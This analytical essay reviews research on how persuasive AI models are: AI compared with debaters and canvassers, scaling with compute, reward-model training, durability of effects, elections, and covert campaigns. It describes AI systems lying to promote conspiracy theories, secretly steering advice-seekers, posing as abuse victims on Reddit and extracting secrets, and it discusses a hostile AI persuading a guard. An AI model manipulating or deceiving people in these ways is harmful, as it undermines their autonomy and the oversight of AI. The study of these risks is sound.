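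Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

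The researchers then made some of the AI models write roughly as much as a debater and take roughly as long to reply. There was no measured difference in persuasiveness between these models and the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Their conversations had as many exchanges as those with the unrestricted models, so people leaving early doesn't explain why the restricted models were less persuasive than the unrestricted ones.

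Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI's advantage comes from how many fact-checkable claims it can fit into a conversation. Slowing the AI down cut the number of claims from about 37 to 12. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the fall in their ratings of how enjoyable the chat was or how well they felt understood. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in average persuasive effect.

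UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports a study in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader, made more arguments, and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. The humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person.

The relationship looks roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount. If the fall from 37 claims to 12 explains all 4.2 points that AI lost when it was slowed down, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. Coaching took the debaters from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6, which should then have gained them 1.6 points. They gained 1.0, which is well within the margin of error of that prediction, so the disappointing result is compatible with the explanation.

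The number of claims explains the tie between the debaters and the slowed-down AI less well. The AI still made about 12 claims to the debaters' 4.6, which should have put it more than 3 points ahead. The debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, or something else they did must have helped.

The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The AI models had instructions to persuade by providing information, which may work better in long messages than in short ones. A model that chose a strategy suited to 55-word replies might have beaten the debaters even at human speed.

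AI's lead is still real, because nobody who uses AI to persuade people has to slow it down. But the reason for the lead affects what we can conclude from it about intelligence. Per word, these models were about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after two rounds of preparation. They pulled ahead by writing more, which a fast writer with an excellent memory can do without understanding people better than the debaters did.

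An advantage in volume is also limited by how fast people read. At 294 words a reply and six or seven replies, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 for the coached debaters. Reading 1,900 words takes about eight minutes at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Twice as much text would take about 16 minutes to read at that speed, so even a superintelligence couldn't fit it into the same conversation. It could pack more claims into each sentence, but doubling the number of claims would add only another 2.6 points if the pattern continued. To do much better in a chat of that length, it would need a method that works better than supplying more information.

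### True claims and false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion and with listeners' sense of having learned a lot. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

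These are only associations, since nobody decided at random which claims would be false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an experiment with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told AI models to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed the models to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants found the AI more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory.

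Truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes in belief than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one. Debunking conversations also led people to write more accurate practice posts for social media, while conversations promoting a theory had little effect on what they wrote. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

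Telling the models to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. A persuader who can't invent facts soon runs out of arguments for a false theory, so the instruction can protect even listeners who don't check whether claims are true. It gives no protection against a hostile system that ignores it.

The participants behaved much more like Enke's participants, who took the numbers on their screens at face value, than like perfect reasoners. They had no colleague to consult, and most had little reason to suspect their partner of lying. A guard who checked every claim elsewhere before acting on it would remove much of the benefit of making many claims, because checking 37 claims takes far longer than reading them.

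### Persuading people to give money

Changing a rating costs participants nothing, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether they would give real money. The researchers chose a charity that favoured the humans, Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of the firm's canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After about ten minutes of conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

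Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The 14.7p difference is statistically solid, with a margin of error of about 3.4p. The paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. If the AI's lead stayed at 14.7p across that range, the ratio could be anywhere from just over two to more than ten. Clark's *Import AI 462* gives a gap of 10.8p, which comes from an earlier version of the paper.

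The AI got 6 more people in every 100 to donate than the canvassers did. Nobody could give more than £1, so these extra donors can account for at most about 6p of the AI's 14.7p lead. Most of the lead must therefore have come from larger gifts by people who would also have given to a canvasser. Getting a willing person to give more is quite different from getting someone to do what they had decided not to do.

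Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because the donations were fractions of a pound and larger decisions may work differently. The participants had just received the money as a bonus, so giving it away left them no poorer than before the study. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the behaviour low-stakes. Even so, giving up real money is harder to dismiss as politeness than a more favourable rating of a policy, and the AI beat the professionals at a task close to their own job.

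Skill at changing opinions may not predict this kind of success. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of AI conversations on attitudes could be unrelated to their effects on behaviour, and conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. They therefore gave the AI one strategy for donations and another for policies. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations they were asked about, such as helping them plan how to give. But people who have just agreed to give may praise everything about whoever asked them, so these ratings are weak evidence of which method worked.

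### What remained after several months

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated them a second time, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

Only the AI still had a statistically detectable effect, though a small one, and its lead over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave away. The researchers had registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, so they had more freedom in how to analyse it.

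Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please the researchers. That is a good argument that the 1.9 points that lasted were a real change of mind, but it can't show how much of the other 11 points was a real change that later faded and how much was never sincere.

The effect on conspiracy theories seemed to last much better, since Costello, Pennycook and Rand still found it after two months. But that follow-up period was shorter, and the subjects differ. Someone who has learned why a conspiracy theory is false may not hear it defended again, while arguments about government policy are in the news every week.

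Fading matters a great deal for a campaign that needs people to vote a certain way months later, but much less for a persuader who wants something immediately. Someone who gives away a password during a conversation can't take it back if they have doubts later. An AI that talks to someone every day could also renew the effect before it fades, but these experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

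### People argue back less with a machine

Listeners may also behave differently when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were chatting with another participant and others with an AI, but an AI wrote all the replies and argued against each person's stated opinion.

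People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many said this was because it can't really hold an opinion or because its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind, so they spend less effort defending their own view and are more open to the other one.

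This could explain part of AI's lead over the human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human, but a reply of almost 300 words that arrives in under a second is a strong clue. The slowed-down AI seemed 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, so people may have argued with it more, as well as receiving less information from it. Long, rapid messages may also give people less chance to think of objections, whether or not they believe a human is writing.

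Other evidence suggests the label isn't essential. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the debunking conversations work even when people think the AI is human. This is compatible with Tomaino's result, since a message can work under either label and still work better under one.

In Salvi and colleagues' debates, about three-quarters of GPT-4's opponents guessed that they were facing a machine. According to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, people who thought they were debating an AI were more likely to shift their opinions, however well the AI performed. By itself, this could mean that people who lose an argument prefer to think they lost to a machine. Tomaino's experiments avoid that problem because the researchers decided what participants believed about their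 partner.

Despite this finding, an AI may still start at a disadvantage when people know what it is. Tomaino's participants had no reason to think that the AI wanted anything from them, and few people have strong feelings about when to exercise. A guard who has resolved to keep a door shut may also see no point in arguing with the AI behind it, but can refuse without arguing. The people most exposed are probably ordinary users who ask a chatbot for advice, mildly disagree with the answer, and don't think it is worth saying so.

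## Judging whether more capable models persuade more

If intelligence brings persuasive power, more capable AI models should be more persuasive than weaker ones, and the difference should keep growing as models improve. Comparing models with one another tests this more directly than comparing them with human experts, because beating experts in a text chat doesn't show how persuasive a much more intelligent system would be.

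Researchers have mostly ranked models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in their initial, general training. This is only a rough measure of ability. Models trained with more compute usually reason better and know more, but two models with the same compute can behave very differently because of what their developers did after that initial training.

### From single messages to conversations

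The earliest large test, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), measured how 720 messages written by 24 models on ten American political issues affected 25,982 people. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the smallest models often failed to do. A model that already does both every time can't become more persuasive by improving at them.

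A single message can't answer objections, however, so it gives a clever persuader little chance to use its abilities. The largest test of conversations is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models for an average of about nine minutes. The reported total of 76,977 participants includes many people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part. Simon's figure of about 10 points for a conversation comes from this study.

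To isolate the effect of size, the researchers took open models, which anyone can download and modify, and gave them the same extra training in conversation. The largest had used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.8 points on the 100-point agreement scale. Across all the models, including commercial ones, the gain was 1.6 points, with a plausible range from 1.1 to 2.1.

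Among the commercial models alone, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 1.9. Size may therefore have stopped mattering for the best models, or differences in how companies train them may have hidden its effect. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to run the study, says that persuasiveness increases with scale for commercial models too. The line through these models' results slopes upwards, but the slope is so uncertain that it could easily be due to chance.

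Persuasion keeps rising with compute, but each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. People often call this a plateau, which isn't quite right, because a curve that was free to level off predicted the results no better than a steady gain per tenfold increase. If that steady trend continued, a model with 100 times the compute of the best models in the study would move people 3.2 points further than their 10.6. Reaching 50 points through size alone would take about 25 tenfold increases, which is far more computing than anyone could ever do, so anyone who expects extreme persuasion needs a reason other than size.

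### What helped more than size

The study also tested several ways of making a model of a given size more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute (all models) | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points |
| Picking the best of several replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Picking the best of several replies (commercial models) | 0.6 points |
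| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | 0.3 points (could be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 points |

The biggest difference, 3.5 points, was between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the training developers do after a model's general training. Based on the trend for size, an equal gain would have taken about 160 times as much compute.

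Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations had no clear effect.

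Instructions also mattered. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while those told to present facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing, worked worse than giving them no particular strategy. According to the paper's summary, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent and instructions by as much as 27 per cent. The 27 per cent is the same gain of 2.3 points, which sounds less dramatic.

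The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were mostly accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when told to use facts and 78 per cent when given other instructions. But the false claims themselves didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't measurably more persuasive. The more persuasive models' extra errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims.

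Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive AI could be with the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal information. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These actually moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. People who had disagreed at the start moved 26.1 points. That is a large effect for a short chat, but someone who started at 20 would still end up slightly opposed, at about 46.

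### Results for newer models

AI models have improved greatly since that study. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, note that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, rose from 1 to 41 per cent between June 2024 and December 2025. They tested seven models on 19,145 people and concluded that recent gains in general ability had made models substantially more persuasive.

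Part of their evidence is that the chatbots persuaded people more than real campaign videos did, whereas an earlier study with an older model had found no difference. One question was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. Conversations raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words, so people in conversations also spent longer on the subject.

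Chen and colleagues ran two experiments, in August and November 2025. The second used newer models from three companies, but both included xAI's Grok 4, so comparing each model with Grok 4 is fairer. The table gives each model's lead over Grok 4, in percentage points of people who took the chatbot's side.

| August model, then November model | Lead on the minimum wage | Lead on tuition fees |
|---|---|---|
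| Claude Sonnet 4, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2, then 6.0 | 3.6, then 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 1.4, then 2.9 | 2.1, then 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | −1.0, then 3.8 | 0.2, then 3.8 |

All six leads grew, by between 1 and 5 points. This is consistent with more capable models persuading more, but the evidence is weak. Each change on the minimum wage has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the six changes aren't independent, because a poor result for Grok 4 in November would have increased all six leads. The November chatbots also always argued against the participant's own view, which may have put Grok 4 at a disadvantage.

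Grok 4 is a reason not to equate persuasiveness with general ability. It scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier model o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments.

The experiments also suggest that facts aren't always the best way to persuade. Chen and colleagues used the fact-based instructions from the 19-model study and found no overall benefit. In November, these instructions raised Claude's effect from 17 to 20 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. Across conversations, citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved, but people moved further when the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as signing a petition. The suggestions may not have caused the larger shifts, since a chatbot may suggest a petition mainly to people it is already persuading.

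*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) is more worrying. It summarises an experiment on nine controversial topics that found a strong positive correlation between a model's general ability and how well it persuaded people. Models trained to reason at length were significantly more persuasive, while less persuasive models often strengthened the opinion they were trying to change. If many of those less persuasive models had low general ability, the correlation may be due in large part to the difference between bad persuaders and competent ones, and would be little help in predicting how much more persuasive the best models will become.

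In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two models that secretly steered people asking for everyday advice had almost identical effects. GPT-4o shifted people's beliefs by an average of 15.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 15.8. But these averages count movement in either direction, so they include people changing their answers at random. With only 115 people in the Gemini group, the comparison could also have missed a difference of several points.

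The 2026 comparison with human experts used newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that AI moved people about 13 points. That is more than the average in the 19-model study but less than the 15.9 points for that study's best combination. The issues and control groups differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign of a leap like the one in mathematics. Data collection ended in May 2026, so these results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

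### An illustration of how much more text could add

In the comparison with human experts, each doubling of the number of fact-checkable claims seemed to add about 2.6 points. We can use this figure to estimate what a superintelligence could gain by supplying more information.

The AI already made about 37 claims in 1,900 words. At an assumed 240 words a minute, a person who spent 14 minutes just reading could get through about 3,400.

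| Change | Number of claims | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| The listener reads for all 14 minutes | 1.8 times as many | 2 points |
| One claim every 17 words instead of every 52 | 3 times as many | 4 points |
| Both together | 5 times as many | 6 points |
| An hour of chat every day for a month | 130 times as many | 18 points |

These figures are only illustrative. Even the 2 points in the first row is a high estimate, because people also need time to think and type. The third row would require a new claim about every four seconds, which hardly anyone could follow. The last row assumes that persuasive effects don't fade between conversations and that the AI can find almost 5,000 relevant claims, and no experiment has tested anything like it. The calculation also depends on the link between claims and persuasion, which the results of Chen and colleagues call into question.

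Still, the table suggests that a much more persuasive system would need better arguments, longer contact or another channel. Speech alone wouldn't let it convey information faster, because people usually talk at about 150 words a minute, which is slower than they read. Any advantage of a voice or a face would have to come from something else, such as warmth or trust.

Arguments do seem to have some room to improve, since the coached debaters tied with the slowed-down AI despite making far fewer claims. By the same calculation, whatever the debaters did better was worth about 3.6 points, so an AI that argued as well as they did while keeping its normal speed might move people about 17 points instead of 13. We can't work out from this calculation how much better arguments could get than the best human ones, which is the part of the question where intelligence matters most.

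### A low ceiling or too little training

Better models might be only slightly more persuasive because listeners can be moved only a little in a short chat, whoever is persuading them. Several results fit this explanation. Human persuaders hardly differed in how persuasive they were, and knowing about the listener added little. Picking the best reply also helped the commercial models much less than the open ones, which were less persuasive to begin with. Hackenburg and colleagues mention influential theories that human psychology puts hard limits on persuasion, and say such limits might restrict further gains.

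The researchers also suggest a different reason for the commercial models' small gain. These models tend to draft very similar replies, so the reward model has little to choose between. Every draft also followed the same instructions, so the reward model could not switch from facts to a story when a story would have worked better. The researchers therefore think their method probably understates what a reward model could do.

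The other possibility is that nobody has yet trained a model intensively to persuade, because every practice attempt needs a person to respond. Training is also difficult because, as Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, the outcome of a conversation shows whether the persuader succeeded but not which of its messages made the difference.

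The 56,283 conversations behind the reward model would have taken about 8,400 hours, or nearly a year of non-stop talking. Collecting that many is slow for a university, but paying participants £12 an hour, roughly what they earned in the 2026 experiments, would cost about £100,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. A company with millions of users could collect more conversations in a day without paying anyone. So cost may explain why researchers haven't trained models more intensively to persuade, but it wouldn't stop a large AI company from doing so.

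Other groups may find the data harder to get. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of the transcripts from their experiments with human experts, partly because transcripts that record how much each listener's views changed could help someone train a persuasive model.

Simulated listeners are an easy substitute for human ones. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model became significantly more persuasive after being trained to persuade another language model. The improvement carried over to simulated listeners that weren't used in training, so it didn't depend only on the quirks of one listener, but the small model was still less persuasive than the best commercial models. Whether such training would make a model more persuasive to people depends on how realistic the simulated listeners are, and language models are still poor at predicting how individuals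 will react to something new.

Rewarding a model for using known tricks may not work either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A developer would therefore have to measure the effect on people, perhaps separately for each subject and country, since the results also varied by subject and country.

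Researchers don't yet agree on which kind of training makes a model more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small model to imitate persuasive arguments and showed its texts to some of their 835 participants. If a random reader of these texts were compared with a random reader of texts from the same model without this training, the first would be persuaded more about 58% of the time. Teaching the model to prefer the more successful of two arguments added nothing. These results are almost the reverse of those in the 19-model study, where imitation failed and choosing between replies worked. But GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text in the 835-person experiment, although it has been persuasive in others, so the experiment may have been poor at detecting persuasion.

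For short chats about policy, a low ceiling on persuasion is a somewhat better explanation, because many different changes produced gains of only a few points. But that evidence comes from light training and existing methods. The 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o also shows that persuasiveness can rise noticeably without an increase in model size, and perhaps without anyone intending it.

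### Results that would tell them apart

A fairly cheap experiment would repeat the reward-model test with more varied drafts. At each turn, a commercial model could write 20 replies, some with facts, some with stories and some with questions, and the reward model could choose among them. If the gain stayed near 0.6 points, that would favour a low ceiling. If it rose to several points, the similarity of the earlier drafts would explain why the first gain was small.

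A better experiment would take models of very different abilities and train each on the responses of 10,000, then 100,000, then a million people. Researchers would test every version on new listeners, with the same time limit. If the listeners themselves limit how far they can be persuaded, all the models should level off at about the same effect, with the more capable ones reaching it after fewer responses. If the problem is too little training, the effect should keep rising with more responses, and the more capable models' lead should grow.

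If one model stopped becoming more persuasive, that would be weak evidence of a limit on persuasion, since its training method might have stopped producing gains. The evidence would be much stronger if several models, trained in different ways, all stopped at the same point. Giving some listeners an hour instead of 14 minutes would then show whether the limit came from the people or from the time they had.

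Even a clear result would apply only to the kind of request the experiment tested. Researchers can measure small donations and mild commitments, but, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, causing participants real harm would be unethical.

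## Comparing the experiments with elections, covert campaigns and long chatbot relationships

A vote matters more to most people than a policy rating or a gift of less than a pound, and researchers can study voting decisions without harming anyone. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had chatbots campaign for candidates in three national elections. Political campaigns have since tried AI on real voters, so researchers can now compare the experiments with real campaigns.

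### Three national elections

Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a bot that supported one side, and then gave a new rating and said how they intended to vote. Chance decided which side the bot took, and the researchers told everyone that they were talking to an AI. The American conversations took place about two months before the 2024 election and lasted roughly six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives these average shifts among people who favoured the other candidate:

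| Election | Participants | Shift toward the bot's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 3.9 points toward Harris, 1.5 toward Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

Science News reports different figures for Americans, with Harris voters moving almost 4 points toward Trump and Trump voters moving 2.3 points toward Harris. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives the same figures as Waldron. In both versions, the bots moved Americans by at most 4 points, and Canadians and Poles by more than twice as much.

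The most likely reason for the gap is that Americans already had firm opinions about Trump, who was running for the third time. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came from about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, an issue few voters have spent years arguing about. People who knew little about politics were also the easiest to persuade.

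The 3.9 points were roughly four times the effect of adverts that researchers had tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections, so those adverts had an effect of about 1 point. But the conversation also took far longer than an advert, as in Chen and colleagues' comparison with campaign videos.

Fewer people changed how they planned to vote than changed their rating of a candidate. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* cites Rand as saying that about one in 10 people in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a new voting intention. Lisa Argyle, a social scientist who did not co-author the research, told Science News that the bot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not what they think of their own. A Trump voter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 still votes for Trump. But a campaign can also gain when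 the opposing candidate's supporters don't vote, and 404 Media reports that the bots made those supporters less likely to do so.

The Spokesman-Review printed part of a conversation in which a Trump supporter ended by saying that Harris was starting to look trustworthy and "i might just vote her instead". Nobody knows whether this person voted for Harris. Typing such a sentence at the end of a friendly chat is easy, and two months of campaigning remained.

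### Looking for a swing in the midterms

Tadepalli thinks persuasion on this scale should have been visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026, since any campaign could buy the technology, but found no sign of it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90 per cent of the spending and lost heavily. If there had been a late swing toward whoever sent the most AI messages, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but they did worse.

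The $187 million figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, adds that this was more than 3,000 times the amount for 2024, which implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 then. Deck gives 90 per cent as the share of adverts that came from Republican groups, whereas Tadepalli applies the figure to the money. Republicans were clearly the heavier users by either measure.

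The Wesleyan Media Project counts adverts that AI tools "generated or enhanced", according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). It finds them by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and checking for artificial visuals. It also looks for deepfakes, videos that depict people doing or saying things they never did. This method misses some adverts, so the total is too low. It also includes adverts for which a human strategist may have chosen the message, written the script and picked the audience, and used AI only to make the pictures. A viewer can't raise an objection to such an advert and get an answer, so its failure to persuade is weak evidence about chatbots.

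The AI adverts were also a small part of the campaign. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) puts spending on all political adverts at almost $3 billion by 9 August, with the most expensive months still ahead. AI adverts therefore made up at most about 6 per cent of the total. If they worked a little better than ordinary ones, the national result would barely have changed.

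James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas, though he might have won by more without the deepfakes. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

### Why the polls can't settle it

Tadepalli puts most weight on the polls, which underestimated Democrats by about 4 points in key races. Tadepalli's inference works only if AI persuasion came too late for the polls to pick up. But Wesleyan had found 33 AI adverts by May and 164 by early September. If those adverts changed minds over the summer, polling in October would have included the change, and the final result would have matched the polls.

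Pollsters also have explanations that don't involve AI. National polls in the last three weeks had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, but the party was heading for a lead of about 14. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of the miss to the models that pollsters use to guess who will vote. Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, attributes it about equally to two errors, one of which involved an unusually large swing to the Democrats among people under 30.

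*Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) reports polling errors of over 9 points in some states. If AI messages had gained the Republicans a full percentage point, nobody could distinguish that gain from errors several times as large. The polls can therefore rule out an enormous effect of AI but not a moderate one. Tadepalli's argument does refute the prediction that the side with the most AI would win.

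A randomised trial, like the trials of human canvassers that Kalla and Broockman collected, would be far more informative than the polls. A campaign could have a chatbot text a random half of its list and then survey everyone on the list.

### How few people answered

Campaign chatbots resemble the experiments much more closely than adverts do. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes bots that work from campaign-approved material, hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, was one of the candidates using them.

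Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Other campaigns also drew few replies. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that in a race for the state's Supreme Court, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied, which is about 0.9 per cent.

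Companies that sell the service give more flattering numbers. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, the firm Vector Political puts the reply rate at 5 to 10 per cent. It also reports 2.5 million texts but only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both rates can be true if each person received several texts, or if the firm didn't count replies such as "stop" as conversations. It says 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply go on to exchange ten or more texts, a much lower threshold than an hour.

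We can combine these rates with the American experiment's results to estimate what a campaign should expect if its chatbot works as well as the one in the laboratory.

| Stage | Assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign sends a text | | 1,000,000 |
| They reply | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| They have a real conversation | 15 in 100 | 1,500 |
| They change how they intend to vote | 1 in 25 | 60 |
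| They still intend this a month later | 1 in 3 | 20 |

Twenty votes in a million would be too few to notice in any election result. The lack of a swing in the midterms is therefore not evidence that the laboratory results were false, since we should expect no visible swing even if the experiments are completely right about the people who do talk to a chatbot.

The same table shows that a more persuasive chatbot would gain little here. If it converted everyone who had a real conversation with it, its votes before the effect fades would rise 25-fold, to 1,500. If it kept its ordinary skill but had that conversation with everyone who received a text, they would rise about 670-fold. The calculation treats people who reply as typical voters, though many of them probably supported the candidate already or wanted to annoy the chatbot.

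### Posing as people on Reddit

A persuader that hides what it is can avoid some of this resistance. In an experiment that became public in 2025, University of Zurich researchers had GPT-4o post comments through anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The researchers did not tell the forum's users or moderators in advance. Users publicly credit comments that change their minds, so successes are easy to count.

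Linch reports that the accounts did better than about 98 per cent of real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors who rated arguments of the same kind put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile. The difference doesn't show how much the model gained from posting in live discussions, because the contractors judged how good an argument looked, while the Reddit users reported whether it had changed their minds.

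The accounts also used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. People who post on the forum agree to let strangers argue with them, but they had not agreed to take part in an experiment, let alone to receive made-up testimony about rape. Someone who had suffered abuse might have taken the false counsellor's advice. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash, so there is no finished paper for others to check.

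Linch thinks the experiment's unfairness makes it more realistic, since anyone using AI for a takeover would lie too. That is a good point about the persuader's methods, but the listeners were unusually easy to reach, because they had asked for someone to change their minds and were waiting to read the replies. About one human user in fifty did as well as the AI or better, so the AI performed like a very good forum debater, within human range. We also can't tell how much the lies helped, because they came together with the arguments.

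There is some evidence that AI can get people to act against a clear incentive. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Gausen describes games that AISI ran with 16,000 people, who had a reason to keep a secret from their conversation partner if that partner was an AI. Gausen calls AI systems superhuman at extracting the secrets. Getting someone to reveal a secret is closer to what a hostile system would want than changing their opinion on a policy. But these secrets mattered only inside a game, and players who believed they were talking to a person had no reason to keep them.

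### Russian and Iranian campaigns

Governments that run covert propaganda have more money than a university and fewer ethical limits. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the campaigns it has caught using ChatGPT. Tadepalli calls these campaigns "hilariously ineffective". None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report got above level 2 on a six-level scale of how far propaganda spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

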